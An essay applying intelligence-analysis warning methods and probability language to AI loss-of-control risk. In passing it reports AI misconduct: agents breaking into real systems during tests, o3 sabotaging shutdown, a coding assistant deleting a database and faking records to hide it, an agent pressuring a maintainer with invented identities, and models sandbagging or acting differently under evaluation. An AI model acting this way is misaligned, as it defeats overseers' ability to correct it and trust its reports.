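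Grabo's analysts wrote chronologies ordered by when each event happened, not by when the report arrived. This matters for AI because incidents can become public months after they happen. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, covers several incidents in which models broke into real systems during tests. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents became public in July, before Anthropic disclosed similar incidents. But the earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April, and OpenAI's agents were planning theirs together in early May. Anyone reading the announcements in July saw a sudden cluster, although the behaviour had been going on at both companies since the spring.

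Grabo also told analysts to treat what they could prove as the minimum of what was happening. Specialists who insisted on identifying each military unit took ten months to accept the presence of the first two North Vietnamese regiments that arrived in South Vietnam in the winter of 1964–65. The advice suits AI capabilities quite well, since a model that has completed a task can do at least that much. It is more dangerous when analysts use it to assume there is more than they have found, which is how they went wrong about Iraq.

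She also said bluntly that ticking items off a list has never produced a warning. The analyst has to weigh each item, and she proposed doing so by asking "how rare is it?", meaning how often it has happened in peacetime, including in crises that ended without a war. Some preparations, such as full national mobilisation or giving commanders authority over nuclear weapons, hardly ever occur unless a country expects to fight. A few signs of that kind deserve more weight than dozens of ordinary troop movements.

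### How much should a sign count?

Grabo's question can be expressed as a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing a sign if the danger is real divided by the chance of seeing it if the danger is not real. Suppose a country calls up its reserves before 80 percent of its attacks, and also in 20 percent of the tense periods that end peacefully. A call-up has a likelihood ratio of 80 to 20, or 4. A sign with a ratio of 1 is useless because it is equally likely either way, and a sign with a ratio below 1 is evidence against the danger.

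To update an estimate, the analyst converts it into odds and multiplies by the ratio. A 20 percent chance of attack means odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by the call-up's ratio of 4 gives odds of 4 to 4, or a 50 percent chance.

People often ask how well a sign fits the danger but not how well it fits harmless explanations. The movement of Egyptian troops up to the Suez Canal in 1973 was fully consistent with an attack, but also with the annual exercise, so by itself it had a modest likelihood ratio. The Soviet evacuation of advisers' families should have counted for much more, because governments rarely evacuate families over another country's military exercise.

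Richards Heuer, the CIA veteran who wrote about hindsight bias, devised a procedure called *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* for making such comparisons. He based it on the observation that analysts tend to pick the most likely explanation, find plenty of evidence that fits it, and stop, without noticing that most of the same evidence also fits the other explanations. Dhami and colleagues (2019) describe the procedure as a guard against this habit, known as confirmation bias.

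Heuer asks analysts to begin by listing every reasonable hypothesis, preferably in a group with varied backgrounds. Specialists alone may not be enough. Grabo recalled that "old China hands" most strongly resisted the idea that China would enter the Korean War. The group then draws a grid with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, including its own assumptions and any expected evidence that is missing. It works along each row, asking how well that piece of evidence fits each hypothesis. A doctor can tell from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but can infer little about which illness it is. Heuer would strike out such evidence when the question is which illness the patient has.

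Next the analysts go down each column and try to disprove the hypothesis at the top. They recheck the few items the conclusion depends on, report how likely all the hypotheses are, and name future events that would change their minds. Heuer illustrated the grid with made-up evidence on whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statements were worthless as evidence, because he might say he would do one thing and then do the other. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents were useful, because Iraq would be more likely to make them if it was planning something.

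Heuer's rule of thumb is to favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. That can mislead, because a sign may be consistent with two hypotheses and still be ten times more likely under one of them. His optional remedy is to write in each cell the probability of seeing that sign if the hypothesis is true. Dividing one cell by another in the same row then gives the likelihood ratio between those two hypotheses.

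An experiment by the AI safety group Palisade Research shows how the method works on a model's behaviour. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials so that it could continue its task. The model may have been confused about which instruction took priority, or it may have put the task ahead of being shut down even when told otherwise. The 79 sabotaged trials fit both hypotheses. Palisade then made it clearer that shutdown took priority, which should have stopped the sabotage if confusion were the whole explanation. Sabotage became less common, but some models still did it, so confusion probably explains only part of the behaviour. Neither result shows that a model values its own survival, because a strong drive to finish the task would produce the same behaviour.

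Grabo had mixed feelings about putting numbers on such judgements. She liked that it forces analysts to commit themselves and exposes hidden disagreements. She wrote that it was not unusual for one analyst to put the chance of an attack at 60 to 80 percent while another put it at 10 to 20, and that the argument that followed might reveal that somebody had never seen a vital report. But the numbers remain opinions, and statistical treatment can make poor data look more accurate than they are. She also thought the technique might neglect the importance of things that have not happened, which is a serious drawback for AI, where so many tests find nothing.

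### A warning scale for loss of control

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who work at the Institute for Security and Technology, have applied indications and warning to the loss of control over AI. They define this as a hypothetical state in which a system departs so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the unwanted results. They propose seven indicators:

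- scheming, or covertly pursuing the wrong goals while appearing to comply
- manipulation of vulnerable users or human operators, including coordination with other AI systems to get around human control
- deception, by false statements or by leaving out key information
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without authorisation, for example restricted tools, permissions or networks
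- goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that works in training and goes wrong elsewhere
- drift, a gradual loss of good behaviour over time

In the scheme, an indicator is a behaviour to watch for, and an indication is a documented case of it. In one such case from 2025, a coding assistant deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing, then created more than 4,000 fake user records that hid the damage. The number and seriousness of the indications set the warning level.

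| Level | What puts the risk there |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, high | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern, two or more indicators in the same system, or incidents growing more frequent or sophisticated |
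| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective, harm on a large scale |

The scale gives people in labs and governments a common vocabulary and requires them to say what they have seen. Its weakness is that the level rises only after somebody observes an incident. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on the framework, Verma explained that the levels should help policymakers see when to pause and intervene before the risk escalates. That works if small failures come before large ones, and the framework assumes that loss of control will most likely emerge gradually. But a model might behave well until it was capable enough to evade control altogether, and the level would then stay low until it was too late. Scheming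 is especially hard to use as an indicator, because people will find fewer signs of it in models that are better at it.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues concede part of this, noting that loss of control could arise in ways nobody has foreseen and that the systems involved may already be in wide use by Level 4.

The scale can also rise for poor reasons. It doesn't adjust for how much AI is used or how thoroughly people search for incidents, so an increase in either will push the level up even if models behave no worse. When Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs, it found that models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations in six of them, or about one in 23,500, and both the count and the rate matter. The indicators are also unweighted. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues include among their indications a finding that about 12 percent of some 7,700 AI-generated code files contained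 security vulnerabilities. That is a real problem, but a careless coding assistant would produce such files whether or not anyone was about to lose control of AI, so the finding's likelihood ratio is close to 1.

In August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology rated the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute at Level 2, though its own table could support a higher rating. In the UK case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The think tank counted three indicators in that case, and its table lists three indicators in a single case under Level 4. The table does not make clear whether one item on a level's list is enough or whether several must apply. A scale meant to trigger decisions needs to settle that beforehand.

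A level is not a probability either. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that even a five percent chance of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. The five percent is their judgement of how much risk justifies attention, not their estimate of the risk, and they give no way to convert Level 2 into a percentage.

Evaluators can set thresholds on what models can do instead of waiting for incidents. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses "red lines" for intolerable outcomes and "yellow lines" as early warnings. A model past a yellow line needs stronger safeguards, and one past a red line should not be developed or released further until the risk falls. The researchers tested 18 models and found that none had crossed a red line or the yellow line for cyberattacks. They could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for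 biological and chemical risks.

Thresholds of this kind can give a warning before anyone is harmed, but they go out of date quickly. A year after those reassuring cyber results, newer models broke into Hugging Face. The thresholds also depend on tests that can detect a capability when a model has it.

### What is a negative test worth?

In this example, all the numbers are invented. Before testing, a lab's experts estimate a 20 percent chance that a new model could help a novice with a biological weapon. Their test detects this capability 60 percent of the time when it is present and gives a positive result 5 percent of the time when it is absent. The test comes back negative. How likely should the experts now think it is that the model has the capability?

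The experts' estimate implies that 200 out of 1,000 such models have the capability and 800 do not. The test misses 40 percent of the 200, which is 80 models, and correctly clears 95 percent of the 800, which is 760. So 840 models get a negative result, and 80 of those have the capability. The chance that this model has the capability is therefore 80 ÷ 840, or about 9.5 percent.

The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. A negative result has a 40 percent chance if the capability is present and a 95 percent chance if it is absent, so the ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.42. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, by this ratio gives odds of about 0.105, which is a probability of 9.5 percent.

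Suppose the lab runs three tests of the same quality and all are negative. If the tests are independent, meaning that a miss on one doesn't make a miss on the next more likely, then 200 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 12.8 dangerous models would test negative all three times, as would 800 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 686 harmless ones. The chance that the model is dangerous falls to 12.8 ÷ 698.7, or about 1.8 percent.

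But the three tests may share a flaw. For example, they may all use the same weak prompts and so miss the same dangers. In the extreme case, the second and third results add no information, and the chance stays at about 9.5 percent however many times the lab runs the test.

| Result | Models with the capability | Models without it | Chance of the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 200 | 800 | 20% |
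| One negative | 80 | 760 | 9.5% |
| Three independent negatives | 12.8 | 686 | 1.8% |
| Three negatives that share one flaw | 80 | 760 | 9.5% |
| One negative from a test that finds the capability only 20% of the time | 160 | 760 | 17.4% |
| One positive | 120 | 40 | 75% |

In this example a positive result is far more informative than a negative one. A positive multiplies the odds by 12 because the test rarely gives false positives, while a negative divides them by less than 3 because the test often misses the capability. If the test detected the capability only 5 percent of the time when it was present, the same as its false positive rate, a negative result would not change the estimate.

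How much a negative test result tells us therefore depends on how often the test would have found the capability if it were there. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests caution about assuming that this rate is high. Musheno notes that scores depend on how a model is prompted and equipped, so evaluators who put in less effort than a determined attacker may miss what the attacker would find. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which models changed their behaviour when they inferred that they were being evaluated. Shanghai AI Lab tested for "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly to hide an ability, and placed several reasoning models in its yellow zone for deception and scheming.

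Tests also tend to share these flaws. A model that recognises one biology test will probably recognise the next. Suppose a model with the capability has a 30 percent chance of recognising every test and hiding what it can do, and each test still detects the capability 60 percent of the time overall. Three negative results then lower the chance that the model has the capability to about 8 percent, only slightly lower than after one negative. Evaluators would learn more from a different kind of test, such as training the model to perform as well as it can, or giving an outside team its own tools and plenty of time.

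A lab can also measure the detection rate directly instead of guessing it. It can take a model known to have a comparable but harmless ability, train the model to hide that ability, and run its usual tests. The share of tests that expose the ability gives a rough idea of how strongly a clean result suggests that a dangerous ability is absent.

The starting figure is also a guess, and it matters as much as the test does. One negative result would have lowered a starting estimate of 5 percent to about 2 percent, and one of 50 percent to about 30 percent. When experts disagree that widely, the estimate should show the whole range, because an average would hide that they still disagree after the test. How to word such a figure and whether 10 percent is enough to act on are separate questions.

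Grabo had seen the same problem in reports from the field. She distinguished a true negative sign, where someone has looked in the right place and not found the expected preparation, from a lack of information. A cable reading "troop movements, negative" was of little use unless headquarters knew which parts of the country the sender had covered. She advised analysts against writing "we have no evidence that" when they had little chance of getting the evidence. Similarly, the observation that nobody has yet caught a terrorist using a chatbot to make a virus is of little use unless someone can say how likely the authorities would be to notice.

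A good track record does not prove much either. Grabo estimated that things are normal about 95 percent of the time, so an analyst who received no information and reported every day that all was well would nearly always be right. Similarly, if a lab's first ten models proved harmless, its tests might be excellent, or they might never have been tried on a dangerous model.

### What can trends add?

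A warning often concerns the next model, which can't be tested yet. Forecasters therefore extend a trend, such as the growing length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, to the level where they think the danger begins. Their estimate is the date when the trend would reach that level.

Small changes in the assumptions can move the estimated date a long way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that models can now complete eight-hour tasks and that the danger begins at 128 hours, four doublings away. If task length doubles every three months, models will get there in a year. If it doubles every six months, they will need two years. And if the danger begins at 32 hours, models on the faster trend will get there in six months. Forecasters tend to argue about the doubling time, but nobody knows quite where to put the threshold, and that uncertainty can matter just as much.

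A trend in one field is also a poor guide to another. Musheno points out that AI training favours skills that are easy to check, such as coding, and that cyber operations happen entirely on computers. Biology requires materials and practical skill. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported that models had beaten expert baselines on a variety of biology and chemistry tests, but the 153-person laboratory trial of that year's models found no significant benefit. A forecaster who extrapolated from written tests would have expected a larger benefit in the laboratory. The trial does not show that the benefit was zero, though, because a study of that size can miss a modest effect.

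Trends can be too reassuring as well. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI's earlier models had encountered the same weakness in the company's sandbox and stopped there. A chart of successful escapes through that weakness would have stayed at zero until newer models got out, but a chart of how far each model got might have given some warning. Forecasters should therefore look for measures that change before the dangerous event happens, such as partial successes and the amount of human help a model still needs.

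Trends are most useful when combined with tests, as long as the same evidence isn't counted twice. If the experts in the invented example chose 20 percent because biology scores had been rising, they should not raise the figure again because of the same scores. A trend can also suggest that a test result is misleading. When a new model does much worse on a dangerous task than its predecessors and its general ability would suggest, it may lack the skill, the evaluators may have failed to elicit it, or the model may be deliberately underperforming. These three hypotheses can be compared in Heuer's grid, and a second team with better tools could help tell them apart.

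The last step in Heuer's procedure is to name the events that would change one's mind, which is especially useful for forecasts. A forecaster who expects a dangerous capability within a year can write down what the next two models should score if the forecast is right, and how low a score would push the date back. Without that record, the forecaster can easily explain a disappointing model as a brief pause and a surprising one as the trend continuing.

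## What do readers understand by "likely", "cannot rule out" or "10 percent"?

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies reported that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who helped run the office that wrote such estimates, what odds the agencies had meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

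Kent then asked the other members of the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20. Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that this troubled him even more than the misunderstanding with the reader. The board had worked on the sentence together without discovering that its members disagreed about whether an attack was likely. A follow-up estimate that spring reported that new developments reinforced the conclusion, but it kept the same phrase, so nobody could tell whether the odds had moved from 20 percent to 30 or from 65 to 75. The attack never came, but that doesn't settle who was right, because an event with a 65 percent chance fails to happen about one time in three.

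A similar phrase reached President Kennedy ten years later. In early 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro. General David Gray, who led the review, later told the journalist Peter Wyden that his group had put the odds of success at about 30 to 70. Their paper gave the plan a "fair chance", by which they meant not a very good one. Kennedy approved a revised plan, and the invasion at the Bay of Pigs collapsed within three days. Nobody knows quite how he read the phrase, and he had other reasons for going ahead, so the wording alone does not explain the disaster. But he would have found it much harder to take "30 percent" as encouragement.

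### From Kent's table to the official scales

After the Yugoslav estimate, Kent and his colleague Max Foster tried to match words of probability to numerical odds. They first gave each of eleven phrases its own odds, but realized that the evidence could never support such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers instead and settled on five ranges of odds.

They also ruled that analysts should use "possible" only for something important that is neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody can estimate, and should never strengthen it with an adjective. Readers who saw the word would then know to make contingency plans, but they would become less alert to it if analysts used it for every minor thing that might happen.

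Some colleagues pasted the table on their office walls, and many others laughed at it. Kent called his more serious opponents "poets". They thought a writer could convey only a general sense of an uncertain matter, and that phrases such as "may well" had a flavour worth keeping. Kent replied that writers who used such phrases were hinting at odds without committing to them. He never got an agreed vocabulary, but the American and British governments now each have one. American analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. British analysts use the "probability yardstick" in the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

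| Kent, 1964 | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: up to about 5% |
| (no term) | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% |
| Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to just under 50% |
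| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% |
| (no term) | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% |
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% or more |

The same probability can get different labels in different countries, even though the scales look alike. If evaluators put the chance that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon at 40 percent, an American analyst would call that "unlikely" and a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility". A minister would probably respond quite differently to those two phrases. NATO's scale differs from both, and its "likely" means 60 to 90 percent. Kent would also have disliked the British term because it puts an adjective in front of "possibility", as did the phrase that caused the trouble in 1951.

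Defining a word on a scale also does not change its tone. Kent noticed that a 30 percent chance of something important is highly significant, yet an analyst who follows the table and calls it "improbable" will sound dismissive. Most warnings about AI catastrophe fall in this part of the scale or below it. On the American scale, a 20 percent chance that a model could help a novice cause mass deaths is on the border between "very unlikely" and "unlikely", and few readers would guess from either term that the matter was urgent.

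Many analysts ignore the scales, which limits how much the scales can help readers. A contributor to The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the American framework, and objects that it makes analysts draw overly fine distinctions, in steps of five percentage points. That objection is overstated, because most of the American bands are between 10 and 25 points wide.

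### What readers make of the words

In an early test, researchers gave 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports a set of sentences that differed only in the phrase of probability, and asked what percentage each phrase conveyed. The officers broadly agreed about "better than even" but disagreed widely about most of the other phrases. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, described the test in *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter of his book on the psychology of analysis, and took it from a 1977 handbook of decision analysis by Scott Barclay and colleagues. The survey is often attributed to Kent, for example in *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (Rakotondravony, Ding and Harrison, 2022), but it isn't in his 1964 essay.

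Heuer worried that vague phrases let readers think a report agrees with what they already believe. For example, someone who believes that AI labs exaggerate can read "may" as "probably won't", while someone who fears the technology can read it as "probably will".

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "likely" as a probability above 66 percent and "unlikely" as one below 33 percent. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) describes an experiment in which people read sentences from the panel's reports and gave their best, lowest and highest estimates of the intended probability. Some readers saw only the words, some could consult the panel's table of definitions, and some saw the numbers beside the words. The last group's estimates came closest to the panel's definitions.

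David Budescu's group repeated the experiment several times. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that in one round readers' average best estimate was 54 percent for "likely" and 44 percent for "unlikely". Their best estimates fell within the official range 21 percent of the time with words alone, 19 percent with a table to consult and 30 percent with the numbers in the sentence. In another round, readers opened the table only about one time in eight. The group went on to test people in 24 countries, and Budescu (2016) told the climate panel that in every sample the public had read its statements as closer to 50 percent than intended.

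The panel's definitions may be partly to blame. Its "likely" covers everything above 66 percent, including what it calls "very likely", and readers may not realise that the ranges overlap. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues therefore ran a similar experiment with the American intelligence scale, whose bands don't overlap. They showed 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, eight statements from American intelligence reports, including a prediction that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. Participants gave the lowest and highest probabilities that the authors might have meant, along with a best guess.

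The researchers measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. Suppose a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15 percent, and the official range is 5 to 20 percent. The two ranges share the 10 points from 5 to 15 and together cover the 19 points from 1 to 20, so the overlap is 10 ÷ 19, or 53 percent.

| What readers saw | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
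|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 32% | 59% |
| Words with a link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Words with a pop-up definition | 40% | 65% |
| Words with the numbers in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the readers who had a link or a pop-up used it, although the instructions pointed it out. Readers of an AI lab's safety report would probably be no more likely to use a glossary at the back.

If brackets help so much, the words may be unnecessary. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) tested this on 1,202 Canadians and Americans. Everyone first saw a version of NATO's scale and then read an invented forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. The forecast gave the chance that half of the civilians would survive or, in other versions, that half would die, which made no difference to the results. Some participants read that this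 outcome was "likely" or "unlikely", others read "a 60% - 90% chance" or "a 10% - 40% chance", and the rest got both the word and the numbers.

When readers saw only words, about 40 percent of their best estimates fell within NATO's range, compared with 69 percent when they saw numbers, with or without words. The median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were almost the same, close to 50 percent. More than a third of the people who saw only words answered between 49 and 51 percent, compared with 6 percent of those who saw only numbers. David Mandel and Daniel Irwin suspect that some people can't turn such words into quantities. Even readers who had looked up the scale moments earlier did worse with words than the groups that saw numbers.

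Willems, Albers and Smeets (2019), in *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases*, surveyed 881 Dutch speakers about 29 phrases and found that statisticians disagreed among themselves about as much as everyone else did. The paper also cites an older finding that people put a higher number on "likely" when the sentence is about rain in Manchester in June than when it is about rain in Barcelona, because they mix the forecaster's word with what they already expect. An official who thinks an AI takeover is science fiction will therefore probably read "likely" as a smaller number than a colleague who has worried about it for years.

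Translation adds another risk when several governments share a warning. Noëlle Rakotondravony and colleagues asked 250 speakers of Arabic, English, French, German and Mandarin to match phrases of probability to grids of coloured tiles, and found that the phrases don't correspond one to one between languages. For example, the study's translators rendered "likely" as *possible* in French and *möglich* in German, both of which usually mean only "possible".

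Odds expressed in words may also change decisions even when readers understand them correctly. Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, gave 200 people in Britain lottery tickets that might pay £2 and asked them the lowest price they would accept for the tickets. When the chance of winning was medium or high, people who had read the odds in words would accept less than people who had read a percentage, even if they later translated the words into the right number. They seem to have disliked not knowing exactly what the phrase meant. However, participants could only win money, and people may react differently when a vague phrase describes a danger.

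Readers also respond to whether a phrase emphasizes that something may happen or that it may not. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which nearly three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when they read that there was "some possibility" it would work as when they read that this was "quite uncertain". Other people had given the two phrases the same numerical probability. A lab could say of the same test result that its safeguards will possibly fail or that they are not quite certain to hold, and executives might well respond more strongly to the first.

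There are two reasons not to give these experiments too much weight. First, most participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, whereas a minister can ask an adviser what a word means. Second, agreement varies from word to word. When 240 American intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers answered a questionnaire in the 1960s, they broadly agreed on the meaning of "likely" and "probable" but not of "possible". However, AI warnings rely heavily on "possible" and similar words.

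### When a language model does the reading

Officials may now first read a warning in a summary written by a language model. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models to rate the probability conveyed by eleven expressions from 0 to 100, ten times each, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed closely with them about "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the other expressions, the models tended to give higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 on average and people at about 37. The models also disagreed most with one another about this word.

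Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, studied the words that models such as GPT-4o use to express uncertainty about their own answers. They used human ratings to build a table of how much uncertainty 115 expressions convey. In most of their tests, the table predicted which answers were wrong better than chance, but often less well than established methods. They attributed part of the gap to models often using words such as "possible" to express less doubt than people would.

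These differences could distort a warning in either direction. A model that reads "possible" as 51 percent might summarise a lab's remote worry as an even chance. A model that uses "possible" to mean 51 percent might lead a human reader to take an even chance as 37 percent or less. Christos Petridis and colleagues also describe earlier research in which models gave the same phrase a higher number when they already treated the attached statement as true. This effect was much larger in models than in people. So a model's summary may depend on which claims about AI risk it already treats as true.

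Neither team tested summaries of real warnings, though, and both used models older than the best ones of December 2026. In the first study, some small models were very inconsistent, but the stronger models' words mostly matched their numbers, so the problem may shrink as models improve. A percentage in the original text leaves any model less to interpret, as long as the model copies it.

### Likelihood and confidence in the hunt for bin Laden

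In the spring of 2011, President Obama's advisers gave him widely different estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, to which CIA analysts had followed a courier. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser describe these estimates in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015), drawing on published accounts. The leader of the CIA team put the chance at 95 percent, others at around 80 percent, and Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, at 60 percent. Some of those who reviewed the evidence went as low as 40 percent. Obama told his advisers that it was a coin flip, and later complained that the probabilities had disguised uncertainty instead of giving him more useful information.

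Friedman and Zeckhauser argued that the participants in this discussion had confused likelihood with confidence. The spread of estimates showed that the evidence was open to argument, which is a matter of confidence, but not that the likelihood was 50 percent. The plain average of 95, 80, 60 and 40 percent is about 69 percent. An average isn't always the best summary, since an adviser with better reasons deserves more weight, but Obama's figure of 50 percent was lower than almost every estimate he had heard.

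Some of the spread came from past experience. Morell explained that he was cautious because he had lived through the mistake about Iraqi weapons, and he told the president that the circumstantial case for those weapons had been stronger than the case for bin Laden's presence. Many of the most confident analysts had been successfully tracking al-Qaeda since 2001. The advisers disagreed less about the compound than about how far to trust this kind of evidence. Obama ordered the raid and bin Laden was there, but one success can't show whether 60 or 95 percent was the better estimate.

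Treating "we don't know much" as "fifty-fifty" is a particular danger with AI. Weak evidence should leave an estimate near where it started, which for a rare catastrophe may be far below 50 percent. If a lab has only two inconclusive tests of whether its model could evade human control, the chance isn't 50 percent merely because nobody is sure. Low confidence should instead affect the decision whether to wait for more evidence. In 2011 waiting carried its own risk, because bin Laden might have moved or learned of the surveillance.

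Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, found the same confusion in experiments with more than 1,000 people, 41 of them intelligence analysts. Statements of low or high confidence mostly moved readers' estimates up or down, when they should mainly have changed how wide a range readers thought plausible. This was true of analysts as well as lay readers. When the researchers put other tasks between the questions, about a quarter of the analysts also gave translations of "likely" and "unlikely" that contradicted each other, such as a best estimate outside their own range.

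To keep readers from confusing confidence with likelihood, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. If analysts write "we assess with low confidence that the model is likely to help novices", readers may take "low" to cancel "likely". The UK Government has analysts rate confidence separately as high, moderate or low, based on the information available, how rigorously they have analysed it and how fast the situation is changing. Where possible, they also state what would raise the rating, which helps an executive decide which test to fund next. Confidence levels are of little use unless analysts explain them. According to the National Intelligence University, the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons was among those that used confidence language without explaining it.

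### The case for numbers

The experiments suggest that numbers convey a writer's meaning better than words do. The best evidence on whether writers' judgments are precise enough to justify numbers comes from forecasting tournaments. In one funded by American intelligence, thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as elections, treaties and wars, and the organisers scored the forecasts once the outcomes were known. A common measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens (0.2 squared) and 0.64 if it doesn't (0.8 squared).

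In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Zeckhauser and colleagues rounded 888,328 of these forecasts to the nearest of a few values, as if the forecasters could use only the official words, and scored them again. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, so the extra detail had been informative. This did not depend on very high or low probabilities, short deadlines or the choice of scoring rule. On the American scale, for example, a forecaster who thinks 57 percent and one who thinks 78 percent must both write "likely", and the reader cannot tell the two estimates apart.

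Working analysts also forecast reasonably well. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian strategic intelligence unit and found that the analysts were good at separating what would happen from what would not, but tended to be less certain than they should have been. Wintle and colleagues report that Barnes introduced numbers in his unit between 2004 and 2011, using phrases such as "*very unlikely* (1/10)". The analysts resisted at first, partly because they feared that readers would think someone had calculated the figures. They grew used to the practice, and Barnes found that they paid more attention to their judgements.

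Numbers may also make decision-makers more careful. In survey experiments with national security professionals, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) found that those who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather more information than those who read probabilities in words. These results are evidence against the common worry that a number will make leaders overconfident.

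### The case against them

The same experiments also found that when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were worst at the task. Friedman has since surveyed nearly 1,900 security officials from more than 40 countries, and ScienceBlog reports that he found an "overwhelming" pattern of overconfidence among both officers and civilians. That differs from the Canadian result, perhaps because the Canadian analysts were forecasting in their own field and had editors who checked their work. A lab's staff should not assume that they resemble the Canadian analysts.

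The British government prefers words because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55 percent would look more precise than it is. Kent had faced the same danger when policymakers insisted on projections of another country's future weapons. His office supplied tables of ranges based on assumptions, and printed a red warning across them in case somebody separated them from the caveats. Probabilities of AI catastrophe carry no such warning, and people often quote them without their caveats.

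Broniatowski (2019), in *Communicating Meaning in the Intelligence Enterprise*, raises a different objection, based on a theory of how people remember and use information about risk. He argues that decision-makers act on the gist of a message, its bottom-line meaning in context, and often lack the background to work out the gist from technical detail. For example, people may be comfortable with a 10 percent chance of rain but would not tolerate the same chance of an aircraft crashing. A minister who reads "10 percent" in a warning about AI may not know whether that is ten times last year's figure, or how much risk a regulator would tolerate from a nuclear power station. This is a good reason to explain a number but a weak reason to omit it.

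Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the hardest case to answer against basing policy on such numbers in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024). Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and astronomers can use physics to estimate the chance of an asteroid strike. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes or a tested theory to calculate from, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard the published figures as guesses with a false air of authority. They point to a 2022 tournament in which the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median forecaster with an excellent track record put it at 0.38 percent. The two estimates still differed by a factor of about eight after the groups had spent months exchanging arguments.

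A good record on ordinary questions is also weak evidence of skill with very small probabilities, because the Brier score gives little weight to small differences in probability. On average, a wrong forecast adds a penalty equal to the square of its distance from the true probability. Someone who says 70 percent when the truth is 60 percent is penalized 0.1 squared, or 0.01, per question. Someone who says 1 percent when the truth is 0.1 percent is penalized 0.009 squared, or about 0.00008. The second forecaster is wrong by a factor of ten, which could completely change what precautions are worth taking, yet receives less than a hundredth of the penalty. A tournament would need an enormous number of such questions to expose the mistake.

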